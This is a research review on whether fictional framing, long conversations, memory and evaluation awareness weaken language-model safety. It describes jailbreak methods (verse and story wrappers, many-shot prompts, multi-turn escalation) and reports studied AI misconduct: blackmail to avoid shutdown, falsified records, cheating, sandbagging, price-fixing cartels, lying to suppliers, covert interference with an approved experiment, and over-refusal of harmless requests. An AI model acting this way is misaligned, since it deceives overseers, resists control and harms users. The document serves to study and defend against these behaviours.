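Choosing attacks because they succeed inflates the results further. The 62% success rate in the poetry paper's abstract comes from 20 poems the researchers wrote by hand, not from the 1,200 converted requests. Claude Opus 4.1 complied with 35% of the hand-written poems but only 5.45% of the converted ones. The two sets asked for different things, so the comparison isn't exact, but the hand-written poems are better evidence of what a skilled attacker can achieve than of the typical effect of verse. The story paper is harder to interpret because it gives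 71.3% as the average for all 40 tales in one table and for the ten most successful in others, though the average for the ten best should normally be higher.

A request framed as fiction may also ask for less than the plain one. In one test in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewrote 265 refused requests for usable harmful content to ask for explanations of the same topics, without adding any fiction. Models always complied with 263 of the new versions. If a story version also softens the request, some of the extra compliance is due to the softer request rather than the story.

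*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) proposes keeping the task's wording fixed and putting the frame, such as fictional role-play, in separate text before it. The role-play experiment kept the request intact in much the same way. A poetry experiment can't keep the wording fixed, because turning a request into verse changes nearly every word.

### Training models to ignore the wrapper

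Developers can try to remove the frame effect with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to a request with or without a wrapper. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected requests that a model refused when they were plain but answered inside a jailbreak. They then fine-tuned the model to respond to the wrapped version with the refusal it had given to the plain one. They also tried training the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match across the two versions.

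The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash show the drawback. The harmful requests in this table were placed inside jailbreaks, many of which used fiction, and the harmless requests were 105 prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Match internal activity | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Match the plain-request answer | 2.9% | 73.1% |
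| Prefer the plain-request answer to the wrapped one | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Copy an older model's refusals | 11.2% | 87.5% |

The method that stopped the most attacks also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Not all of those requests were fiction, so the figure only roughly indicates how often novelists would be refused, and with 105 prompts it could be off by several percentage points in either direction. Refusals of harmless requests were also harder to judge. On deliberately difficult cases, the researchers agreed with their AI judge about these refusals 79% of the time, compared with 91% for harmful answers. They expect that adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training would reduce the unwanted refusals, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

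Matching internal activity stopped far fewer attacks, but it sometimes produced a kind of answer that would be better than a flat refusal for many fictional requests. When the model was asked to play a boastful expert and explain how to make a drug ingredient, it stayed in character and boasted without giving the instructions.

A newer method comes from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. The model writes its own answer to the wrapped request, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores that answer token by token. For each token *yₜ*, given the answer so far, training tries to reduce

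*δₜ* = log *P*(*yₜ* | wrapped request) − log *P*₀(*yₜ* | plain request),

where *P* is the probability under the model in training and *P*₀ the probability under the frozen copy. A token that begins a helpful answer to a harmful request gets a large *δₜ*, because the frozen copy would almost certainly have refused.

On 100 new harmful requests, the method cut the success rate of fixed jailbreaks from 32–38% to at most 1% in three small open-weight models. It was almost as effective against an attacker model trained specifically to defeat it, which broke the undefended models about 97% of the time. The improvement over the older method is less clear, because the paper's abstract implies that the attacker beat the older method about 13% of the time, while its results section gives an average of 5%.

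Han and colleagues present one refusal as a success, but a screenwriter might disagree. A user asks for a film scene in which a swindler contacts and tries to trick a victim. The model trained with the older method starts writing the scene, while the model trained with the new method refuses. Such scenes are common in crime films, so refusing makes sense only if this one would have taught the audience how to commit fraud. The training objective cannot account for that, because it defines the correct response to a fictional request as whatever the model would have said to the same request without the fiction.

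This may be a general weakness of consistency training. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models to ignore hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, which suggests the models had learned to ignore hints in general rather than to judge them. A fictional frame is sometimes an excuse for a harmful request and sometimes a real reason to answer differently, so a model that ignores it will serve writers badly.

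### Why these experiments can't show desensitization

The paired experiments measure how the framing of a request affects compliance. A model that complies with 8% of requests in prose and 43% in verse had both tendencies before the experiment began. Answering 1,200 poems doesn't change its weights, so it causes no lasting change. Among these experiments, only the defences changed a model's weights, using fictional requests to train it to refuse more often.

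## Experiments that repeat the exposure within one conversation

Repetition is thought to cause desensitization in people, and this is easiest to test in a model within a single conversation. The model's weights stay fixed, but each reply it writes becomes part of the text it continues from. Documents usually continue as they began, so a transcript in which an assistant has answered ten harmful questions makes the model more likely to answer an eleventh. Researchers call this in-context learning. The same ability lets a model translate a sentence after seeing a few translated examples, and it applies to unwanted behavior too. *Old Habits Die Hard* reports that a model that starts inventing facts or agreeing too much with a user often keeps doing so in later replies.

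### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts filled with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by a new harmful question. Another model had written the exchanges in advance. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 consistently got it to give a harmful answer. Examples of discriminatory answers alone did not get the model to help with deception, but examples from many topics other than deception did.

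The likelihood of a harmful answer followed a power law:

−E[log *P*(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *Cn*⁻ᵅ + *K*

*n* is the number of examples, *P* is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, log is the natural logarithm, and E is an average over many questions. The left side measures how improbable the harmful answer is, and is zero when the answer is certain. *K* is a floor that the left side can't go below, however many examples there are. *C* is the height above that floor with one example, and *α* controls how fast the height shrinks as examples are added.

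To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that *C* = 10, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With one example the left side is 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.005%. With 16 examples the left side falls to 2.5 and the probability rises to about 8%. The probability is about 29% with 64 examples and about 54% with 256. A model with these values could look safe in short tests and fail in long ones.

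Ordinary safety training raised *C* but did not reduce *α*, and training on examples of the attack itself did not reduce *α* either. In the illustration, doubling *C* to 20 means an attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 29%. This helps if the context window is short, but context windows have grown a great deal. Larger models had a higher *α*, so they picked up the pattern faster.

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws for harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. This suggests that the harmful examples work through general pattern learning and don't require a special process that wears down the model's reluctance.

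Later results are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. *PANDAS* (2025), which also tested models of about that size, found that more examples did not consistently make attacks more successful. The first paper measured how likely an answer was, while the second measured how often attacks succeeded. An answer can become steadily more likely without the model giving it more often in a small test.

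Anthropic warned other developers before publishing the 2024 study and added defences to its own systems, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows*. One defence that Anil and colleagues tested, a written warning before and after the user's text, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% when the prompt contained 205 harmful examples. Putting examples of refusals at the start only cut it to 54%. The position of the safe examples may matter, because *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports large reductions from a single one at the end. The warning's effect suggests that the harmful examples had not destroyed the model's tendency to refuse, since a few sentences could hardly have restored it.

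### Harmful content or sheer length

A prompt with 256 harmful examples is also very long, so a fair test needs to compare it with harmless text of the same length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on Llama and Qwen models, using 50 harmful questions that the models refused when asked directly. The researchers filled the context with harmful exchanges, harmless ones, a mixture, one exchange repeated hundreds of times, or meaningless filler.

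Harmless exchanges and meaningless text weakened refusals about as much as harmful exchanges did, and in the Llama models harmless exchanges weakened them more. This is strong evidence against exposure to harm being the cause, at least in these models. However, the main comparisons began with an instruction that pushed the model toward compliance. The models mostly resisted under an ordinary safe instruction, except when the context was near its maximum length. Long contexts may therefore have made the models worse at resisting a bad instruction, without having much effect by themselves.

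*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, offers a theory that predicts something different. In this theory, a model starts out favouring safe behaviour, and each harmful example counts as evidence that the harmful pattern applies. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of safety and each example halves them, ten examples bring them to about even. The theory also holds that similar examples add less evidence than varied ones, which fits the 2024 results. But it implies that harmless examples should count as evidence for safety, and they did not help in Kim and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that harmless examples also show the assistant answering every question.

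In other tasks, the content of the history can matter more than its length. In *The Memory Curse in LLM Agents*, seven models played cooperation games over 500 rounds. Access to a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 model-game combinations, but cooperation returned when the researchers replaced the history with cooperative records of the same length. A study of fictional violence could similarly replace the violent history with a nonviolent one of the same length.

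### Escalation and repeated attempts

Real users can't usually insert hundreds of invented exchanges, but they can ask for a little more each time. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) takes its name and method from the psychological finding that people who agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were later more willing to display a large one. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, attacks that escalate this way have average success rates of 84 to 94%.

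These rates are often taken to show that a conversation wears a model down. *AutoAdv* (2025) makes this argument for an automated attack that succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. But an attacker with five turns also has five chances. If each chance had an independent 35% probability of success, at least one of the five would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 88%

of the time, with no erosion at all. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others, so there may still be some erosion in the 86%. The comparison just can't show it. *MT-JailBench* (2026) makes a related point, that one attack may outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget.

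*M2S* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It condensed multi-turn attacks into single prompts, which often worked as well as the original conversations or better. Much of the attacks' success therefore came from their content, and little from the back-and-forth. In *ADVERSA* (2026), four of 15 adversarial conversations succeeded, three of them in the first round. Four successes are too few to estimate a rate, but gradual erosion would tend to produce successes in later rounds.

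### Safe answers by turn

Measuring the share of safe replies at each turn avoids counting the extra chances to give an unsafe reply that come with a longer conversation. Salmani and Lewis (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* for three open-weight models and two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same goal. The longest conversations had 51 replies.

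| Model | Request | First reply safe | Sixth reply safe | 51st reply safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Much of the decline came early, and it continued even as an automated classifier rated more of the user's messages safe. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation history matters as well as the latest message. They caution that a user can still pursue a harmful goal through a follow-up that looks innocuous.

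This is probably the clearest demonstration of safety declining over a long conversation, but it has no harmless conversation of equal length for comparison, which is a serious gap given Kim and colleagues' results. The user also relied on persistence rather than fictional framing, so the experiment provides little evidence about stories or games. And it used only two requests and one automated judge, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

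Other studies suggest that the decline is not always steady. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated users said they intended to treat themselves, then asked follow-up questions. Unsafe answers rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Among conversations that began safely, Grok 4.3 later gave an unsafe answer in 24.4%, the lowest share of any model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.2%, the highest. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical test, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5 over three turns. However, the follow-up questions differ from the opening one, so some of these changes may come from the questions themselves rather than from the earlier turns.

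An agent's history also includes actions. *History Anchors* (2026) showed 17 models a record of harmful steps that an agent had supposedly already taken, then let them choose the next step. With a neutral prompt, the leading models almost never continued the harm. When the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to stay consistent with earlier behaviour, those models chose an unsafe action at least 90% of the time. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview switched to unsafe actions after one harmful step in the record, and GPT-5.5 after three.

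### Conversations that make models stricter

Earlier turns can also increase refusals, contrary to the simple view that they erode them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested nine commercial models on 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about some class of institution. Answering one harmless factual question first made every model less likely to give the opinion, by 17.8 percentage points on average.

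After refusing a larger request for a contentious opinion, Claude Opus 5 answered a smaller one 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked directly, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. These requests were for opinions, not dangerous instructions, and the increase for Opus 5 did not appear with requests from publicly available safety benchmarks.

In *The Violation State* (2026), a single refusal led a model to refuse unrelated requests later in the same conversation, although the tests were manual and used only one web interface. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that models' answers to simulated children often got worse over a conversation. The decline came mainly from more generic refusals and less emotional support, and harmful content did not generally increase.

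The most relevant evidence on role-play comes from Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. At ten points in each dialogue, they inserted questions from a standard safety test. They also ran dialogues of the same length without a character, a control that most studies lack.

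At the start of the dialogue, models playing a character answered more harmful questions than models without one. This gap shrank over the dialogue as the models playing a character refused harmful questions more often. For example, Gemma 3 playing Lestat at first stayed in character and answered a question about causing pain, but refused it outright after 102 rounds.

A likely explanation is that the instruction to play the character loses influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. If so, Gemma became safer because it had partly stopped playing Lestat. A developer's safety instructions could lose influence in the same way during a long chat, which would look like erosion even if the user had said nothing harmful.

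The role-play was harmless, consisting of interview questions or everyday tasks such as planning a trip. The experiment therefore shows that long role-play alone need not reduce refusals, but it didn't test the effect of a hundred rounds of fictional torture. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' method would suit that test well, with the harmless dialogues as the control.

### A role-play that turns real

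In a long role-play, a model also has to notice when what the user says is no longer part of the fiction. Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* describes a small test of this from May 2026. The independent research lab gave twelve models a five-turn role-play in which the user gradually begins to show real distress. It ran the scenario ten times per model and scored each conversation from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that none of the failures it was looking for appeared.

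Claude Haiku, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 1.000, and Claude Sonnet scored 0.956. Three OpenAI models scored between 0.516 and 0.669, and their results varied from run to run. GPT-4.1, Grok-4, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models scored 0.337 or less, with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest at 0.065. These five models all came out in 2025 or earlier, so their age may explain some of the difference.

Telos published the results as a blog post and had not yet released its full method. Ten runs of one scenario show how consistently a model handles that scenario, but not how it would handle others. The post reports no comparison in which the user shows the same distress without a role-play, or in the first message. A low score could therefore mean that the fiction hid the warning signs, that five turns of role-play had weakened the model's caution, or that the model handles distress badly in any setting.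 In the first case, the model would have misread the setting, which could seriously harm users in long chats but can happen without desensitization.

### Reminders and new conversations

If earlier context has only outweighed a model's caution, a reminder should restore that caution. Wang, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) on eight open-weight agents whose instructions had included a jailbreak. They stopped each agent just before it could take an unauthorized action and gave it either a neutral reminder or one about safety and permissions.

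The results varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorized action after both kinds of reminder in 85.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. The safety reminder worked best on Gemma-3-12B, but it turned a failed or unsafe run into a safe, completed one in only 19.3% of cases. It also sometimes interfered with harmless tasks. In 13.1% of the tests on these tasks, Mistral-Small-24B completed the task after the neutral reminder but not after the safety reminder. The researchers replaced the jailbreak with harmless text in half of the tests, but these rates combine both halves, so they don't show how much removing the jailbreak helped.

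Some benchmarks can't detect recovery. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests AI companions, marks a whole dialogue unsafe if any reply in it is unsafe. That makes sense for counting harm, since the user has already read the unsafe reply, but a study of erosion needs a separate score for each reply, including those after the role-play ends.

A new conversation should completely reset a model without stored memory, and researchers mostly assume that it does. The study of opinion requests, for example, began a new conversation for every trial, and its comparisons depend on one trial not affecting the next. Salmani and Lewis did not repeat the opening requests in new conversations after the long ones, and Telos reports no such check.

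### Memory across sessions

That check is worth running when a model has persistent memory, because a new session can then carry over material from earlier ones. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that stored interactions can make temporary failures persistent.

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) followed a user who repeatedly told OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to handle similar requests directly and skip extra checks. Over about two dozen messages, the agent wrote these looser defaults into its long-term memory. Because no single message caused the change, this is the closest experiment yet to showing erosion across sessions, but it involved routine office work and no fiction.

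*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) tested whether misleading content an agent picked up in the background could affect a later session. When the agent could not search the web, the content did so in 17.8% of cases with the weakest prompt to save information and 75.6% with the strongest. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which remembered personal details, though true, made a harmful request look legitimate.

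Nobody appears to have measured whether memories of fictional violence make a model refuse fewer plain requests in later sessions. The before-and-after test with a harmless control group would also work here, with saved memories in place of training. Deleting the memories and repeating the questions would show whether the memories caused any change.

The result would probably depend on whether the notes keep the fictional context. A note that the user likes detailed answers about poisons, without warnings, leaves that context out. A note that the user enjoys writing crime novels keeps it, and could even help the model recognize a request that doesn't fit that context.

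## Experiments on models that suspect a test or a simulation

In the experiments with stories and role-play, a user told the model that its situation was unreal. Models also reach that conclusion by themselves. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* describes an early case from 2024. Claude 3 Opus used a sentence that someone had planted among hundreds of pages of essays to answer a question about pizza toppings, then added that the sentence might be a joke or a test of its attention.

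Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. Developers mostly worry that an aware model will behave better than usual and pass a test it should fail. The comparison with soldiers raises the opposite worry, that a model that thinks nothing is real will do things it would otherwise refuse to do. There is evidence for both effects, and which one occurs seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for.

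### How researchers detect suspicion

The simplest method is to ask the model whether the task it just completed was a test. According to Nadeau, models in early studies answered correctly about 75% of the time. But the question itself may suggest the idea, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had considered it during the task.

Researchers can instead search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. Another model scored each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the tested model adapts its strategy to the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. Some commercial models mention tests much more often. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the safety lab Apollo Research found such remarks in 16%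 of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of those from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model's lower rate could mean that it is less suspicious or that it writes less about its suspicions.

A probe looks for suspicion in the model's internal activity. Let *a*(*x*) be the list of numbers that represents this activity, at one layer of the network, when the model has read the last token of prompt *x*. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested real use (*x*⁺) or an evaluation (*x*⁻). The average difference gives a direction,

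*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(*xᵢ*⁺) − *a*(*xᵢ*⁻)],

and the score of a new prompt is how far its activity extends along that direction, *a*(*x*) · *v*/‖*v*‖. A high score means that the prompt resembles real use. At the best layer, a randomly chosen real prompt outscored a randomly chosen test prompt more than 70% of the time in all six models, where chance would give 50%. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had already separated the two kinds of prompt this way in Llama 3.3.

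However, the probe scores barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and a random direction predicted these mentions at least as well in four of the six models. A model can apparently represent a prompt as a test without this affecting what it writes, so a probe score alone is weak evidence that suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

### How researchers change it

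Telling a model about its setting can change whether it believes it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a recognizable marker when it perceives a test. Adding a line that said the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Saying that the model was deployed reduced it much less, perhaps because people also evaluate deployed models.

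Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and let the model continue from there, but this can miss awareness that the model never wrote down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in test-like settings. Resampling removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, but the model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like settings. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

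The third way is steering, which adds a direction such as *v* to the model's internal activity while it writes. Heidari and colleagues used it to make three of four models mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on their scale. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, responded irregularly and sometimes wrote nothing. Steering can therefore damage a model as well as change its beliefs, which makes any misbehaviour it causes harder to interpret.

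### When suspicion improves behaviour

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. An AI agent with access to a fictional company's email read messages showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test.

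The researchers sorted these runs by what Claude said and did not control what it believed. Claude may have been more likely to comment on the implausible plot in runs where it was already heading toward refusal. The gap of almost 49 points is therefore not a reliable estimate of the belief's own effect.

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the effect more directly by editing o3's reasoning. Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they inserted such reasoning from other transcripts. Hobbhahn notes that the edits did not account for all of the behaviour, possibly because some awareness remained after they removed the reasoning that showed it.

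Anthropic got a similar result by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, internal patterns associated with "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. Suppressing such patterns made the model mention tests less and, in some cases, misbehave more. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported that suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in the original scenario.

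That later work was part of Anthropic's research on a small set of internal patterns that Claude can use flexibly across many tasks. When the researchers blocked the whole set, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. Suppressing only the patterns related to tests is far more selective, but it might still impair the model's judgment slightly. Another team's experiments with an open-weight model also give reason for caution, because unrelated directions sometimes worked as well as ones chosen to suppress awareness. Even so, the rise to 7% is a good reason not to take the original 0% at face value.

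Outside testers reached much the same view of this model. Apollo said it could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Anthropic later withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model so often remarked that they were tests. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the company's report in which Anthropic says it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in similar real situations.

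Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed remarks about tests in open-weight models' reasoning and found limited effects on behaviour, according to a draft report by Jonnalagadda (2026). Awareness of being tested may therefore matter much less in some models than in others.

### Gemini's puzzles and simulations

Researchers at Google DeepMind (2026) studied Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often misbehaved while writing that its situation was artificial. They tested it in three publicly available environments, which they chose because its behaviour there was striking.

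The first, ODCV-Bench, contains 40 tasks in which an agent's assignment conflicts with ethics. In one, the agent must make a clinic's patient records 100% complete before an audit. It can invent the missing data or let the clinic fail the audit. The researchers ran two versions of each task five times each, for 400 runs per model.

In the second environment, Secret Number, the agent had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. It could also open the file containing the answer, but the instructions prohibited cheating. The researchers ran this version 30 times, and 30 more times with an added line allowing the agent to give up. Gemini cheated somewhat less with the added line, but still often.

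The third test was the blackmail scenario, which they ran 100 times per model after removing some wording that seemed to push the agent toward scheming. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also took all the tests and reliably avoided unethical actions, which shows that a model could recognize the right course in each environment.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged the transcripts. It scored ethics from 0 to 2 based on everything the agent did and wrote. When the agent was a Gemini model, it also scored awareness from 0 to 5 based on the agent's full reasoning. The researchers counted a score of at least 2 as clear awareness that the situation was not what it appeared to be. They did not score awareness in Claude or GPT because they had only summaries of those models' reasoning. They reviewed many of the judgments by hand, and GPT-5.4 gave similar results on a sample.

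Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in clearly aware runs as it did overall. Within the aware runs, its behavior varied with what it thought was happening. It avoided unethical actions when it suspected an adversarial trap, such as an attempt to trick it into a violation, and committed fewer when it thought someone was evaluating its ethics or safety. It committed more when it thought the scenario was a puzzle, a test of ability, or a simulation or role-play without real consequences.

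In the puzzle cases, models often mentioned capture-the-flag exercises, where the goal is to find an unconventional way in. In one blackmail run, Gemini listed the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive, called them "a classic puzzle setup" and concluded that blackmail was the solution. A scenario written to leave only one way out may well resemble a detective story, which gives its readers clues in much the same way.

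Some runs are hard to categorize. In an ODCV-Bench task, Gemini identified "a classic AI ethics test", wondered whether there was an ethical trap, and then falsified the data anyway, saying "this is an incredibly clever puzzle!" In a blackmail run, it described the prompt as an AI safety sandbox and sent the threat. The researchers also disagreed with each other about whether one of their examples of simulation reasoning belonged in that category.

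They say that their evidence is correlational. Gemini might misbehave because it sees a puzzle, or something else about a run might cause both. Their judging method could also have strengthened the pattern. When Gemini considered several explanations, they told the judge to choose the one that most influenced what Gemini did next. If Gemini mentioned both an ethics test and a puzzle before cheating, the judge would therefore tend to classify the run as a puzzle, and if it mentioned both before refusing, as a safety test. This can't explain the pattern in runs where Gemini considered only one explanation, but it may have made the four categories look more different than they were.

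The DeepMind team doubts that models call a scenario a puzzle just to excuse their behaviour. Alignment tests usually grade what a model does, so a model that writes "this is a puzzle" and then blackmails someone still fails. The excuse would help only if the model anticipated that researchers would later read its reasoning and forgive it, and the team sees little evidence that current models plan that far ahead.

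This is a good argument against a calculated excuse, but it is less persuasive against ordinary rationalization, which doesn't require a plan to fool anyone. People often come up with reasons for something they were going to do anyway, and a model trained on their writing could do the same. This objection doesn't affect the team's main claim, which is only that noticing that a situation is artificial does not reliably make a model behave better.

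### Tests of ability and tests of safety

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, using harmful requests instead of agent tasks. The experiment ran Qwen3-32B on the 55 prompts from a safety benchmark that produced the most remarks about testing. The model complied 57.3% of the time on average when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, but 25.2% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its limits.

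They then took 52 responses in which the model had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a short remark about testing, and generated 50 continuations of each. Ten of 11 remarks changed compliance in the predicted direction compared with a neutral "The user is testing me." The remark that the user was testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions led to 21.9 points more compliance than the remark that the user was testing its ability to refuse. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same general pattern.

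This is stronger evidence of causation than DeepMind's, because the researchers chose which remark each response contained. But it doesn't show that suspecting an ability test makes a model less safe than believing the request is real. Across the original responses, Qwen refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of ability and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety. Qwen therefore refused more often when it mentioned either kind of test, whereas Gemini did worse than its average in its puzzle runs.

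The distinction also complicates steering experiments. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen toward awareness, the share of aware responses that mentioned only a test of ability rose from 28.9% to 57.0%, while the share that mentioned only safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. An experimenter who treats awareness as a single quantity might miss that steering mostly changed the type of awareness.

A model can recognize a safety test but misjudge what would pass it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story a model has been given. In their example, a model correctly concludes that someone is testing its alignment, then wrongly concludes that the right answer is to follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

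Their measurements of o3 show that awareness and misconduct can rise or fall together. In one task, the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Between a late stage of its training and its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Over the same period, in a task about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The training in between changed many things, so these figures don't establish a cause. In the second task, o3 may also have continued metagaming but stopped writing it down.

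*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some support to the idea that models are less cautious when nothing seems to be at stake. Abdelnabi and Salem steered open-weight models toward and away from awareness of being tested, and they warn that models may comply more readily with harmful requests that appear to have no real consequences. They compared "real" requests with "hypothetical" ones, but Nadeau points out that both sets were invented and often obviously fake. The comparison therefore can't show how the models would treat a genuine request.

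### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run imaginary vending-machine businesses, where they have many chances to cheat without the contrived emergency of the blackmail scenario. Radio Royal reports that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to make money, saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds. When competing with other models, it formed a price-fixing cartel and then raised its price for Kit Kats by 75% when a rival ran short. Andon Labs attributed this behavior partly to the instruction and partly to the model apparently having worked out that it was in a simulation.

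Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes similar behaviour in a later model, Claude Fable 5, which formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. The earlier Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 and two rival developers' models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, began coordinating prices by email after learning that their machines would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

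In simulated-business tests, Claude has sometimes called its surroundings a simulation before acting unethically. It seems to have acted this way because it believed nothing was real. One reply is that Claude never committed insurance fraud, although it could have. If it had believed that nothing it did mattered, it would have had no obvious moral reason not to.

The reply is reasonable, though the fraud might have looked unprofitable or risky. It also fits a narrower version of the claim, in which the model treats sharp dealing as part of a business game but still regards fraud as off limits, much as people bluff at poker but would not steal chips. The tests had no matching real business, so it is unclear whether that restraint would extend to real customers. Anthropic has an agent running a real shop in an office, so it would be possible to compare the two settings using the same model,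 instructions and opportunities.

### Anthropic's case studies from summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for misconduct in more ordinary simulated workplaces. An automated auditor played the other characters. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, then ran each of three agent scenarios 20 times per model. They chose their main transcripts from runs in which the model had not mentioned being tested. They also adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so the misconduct rates are not a reliable way to tell which models are safest.

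In a scenario set inside an AI laboratory, an agent objected to an experiment that its superiors had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, although many did so openly.

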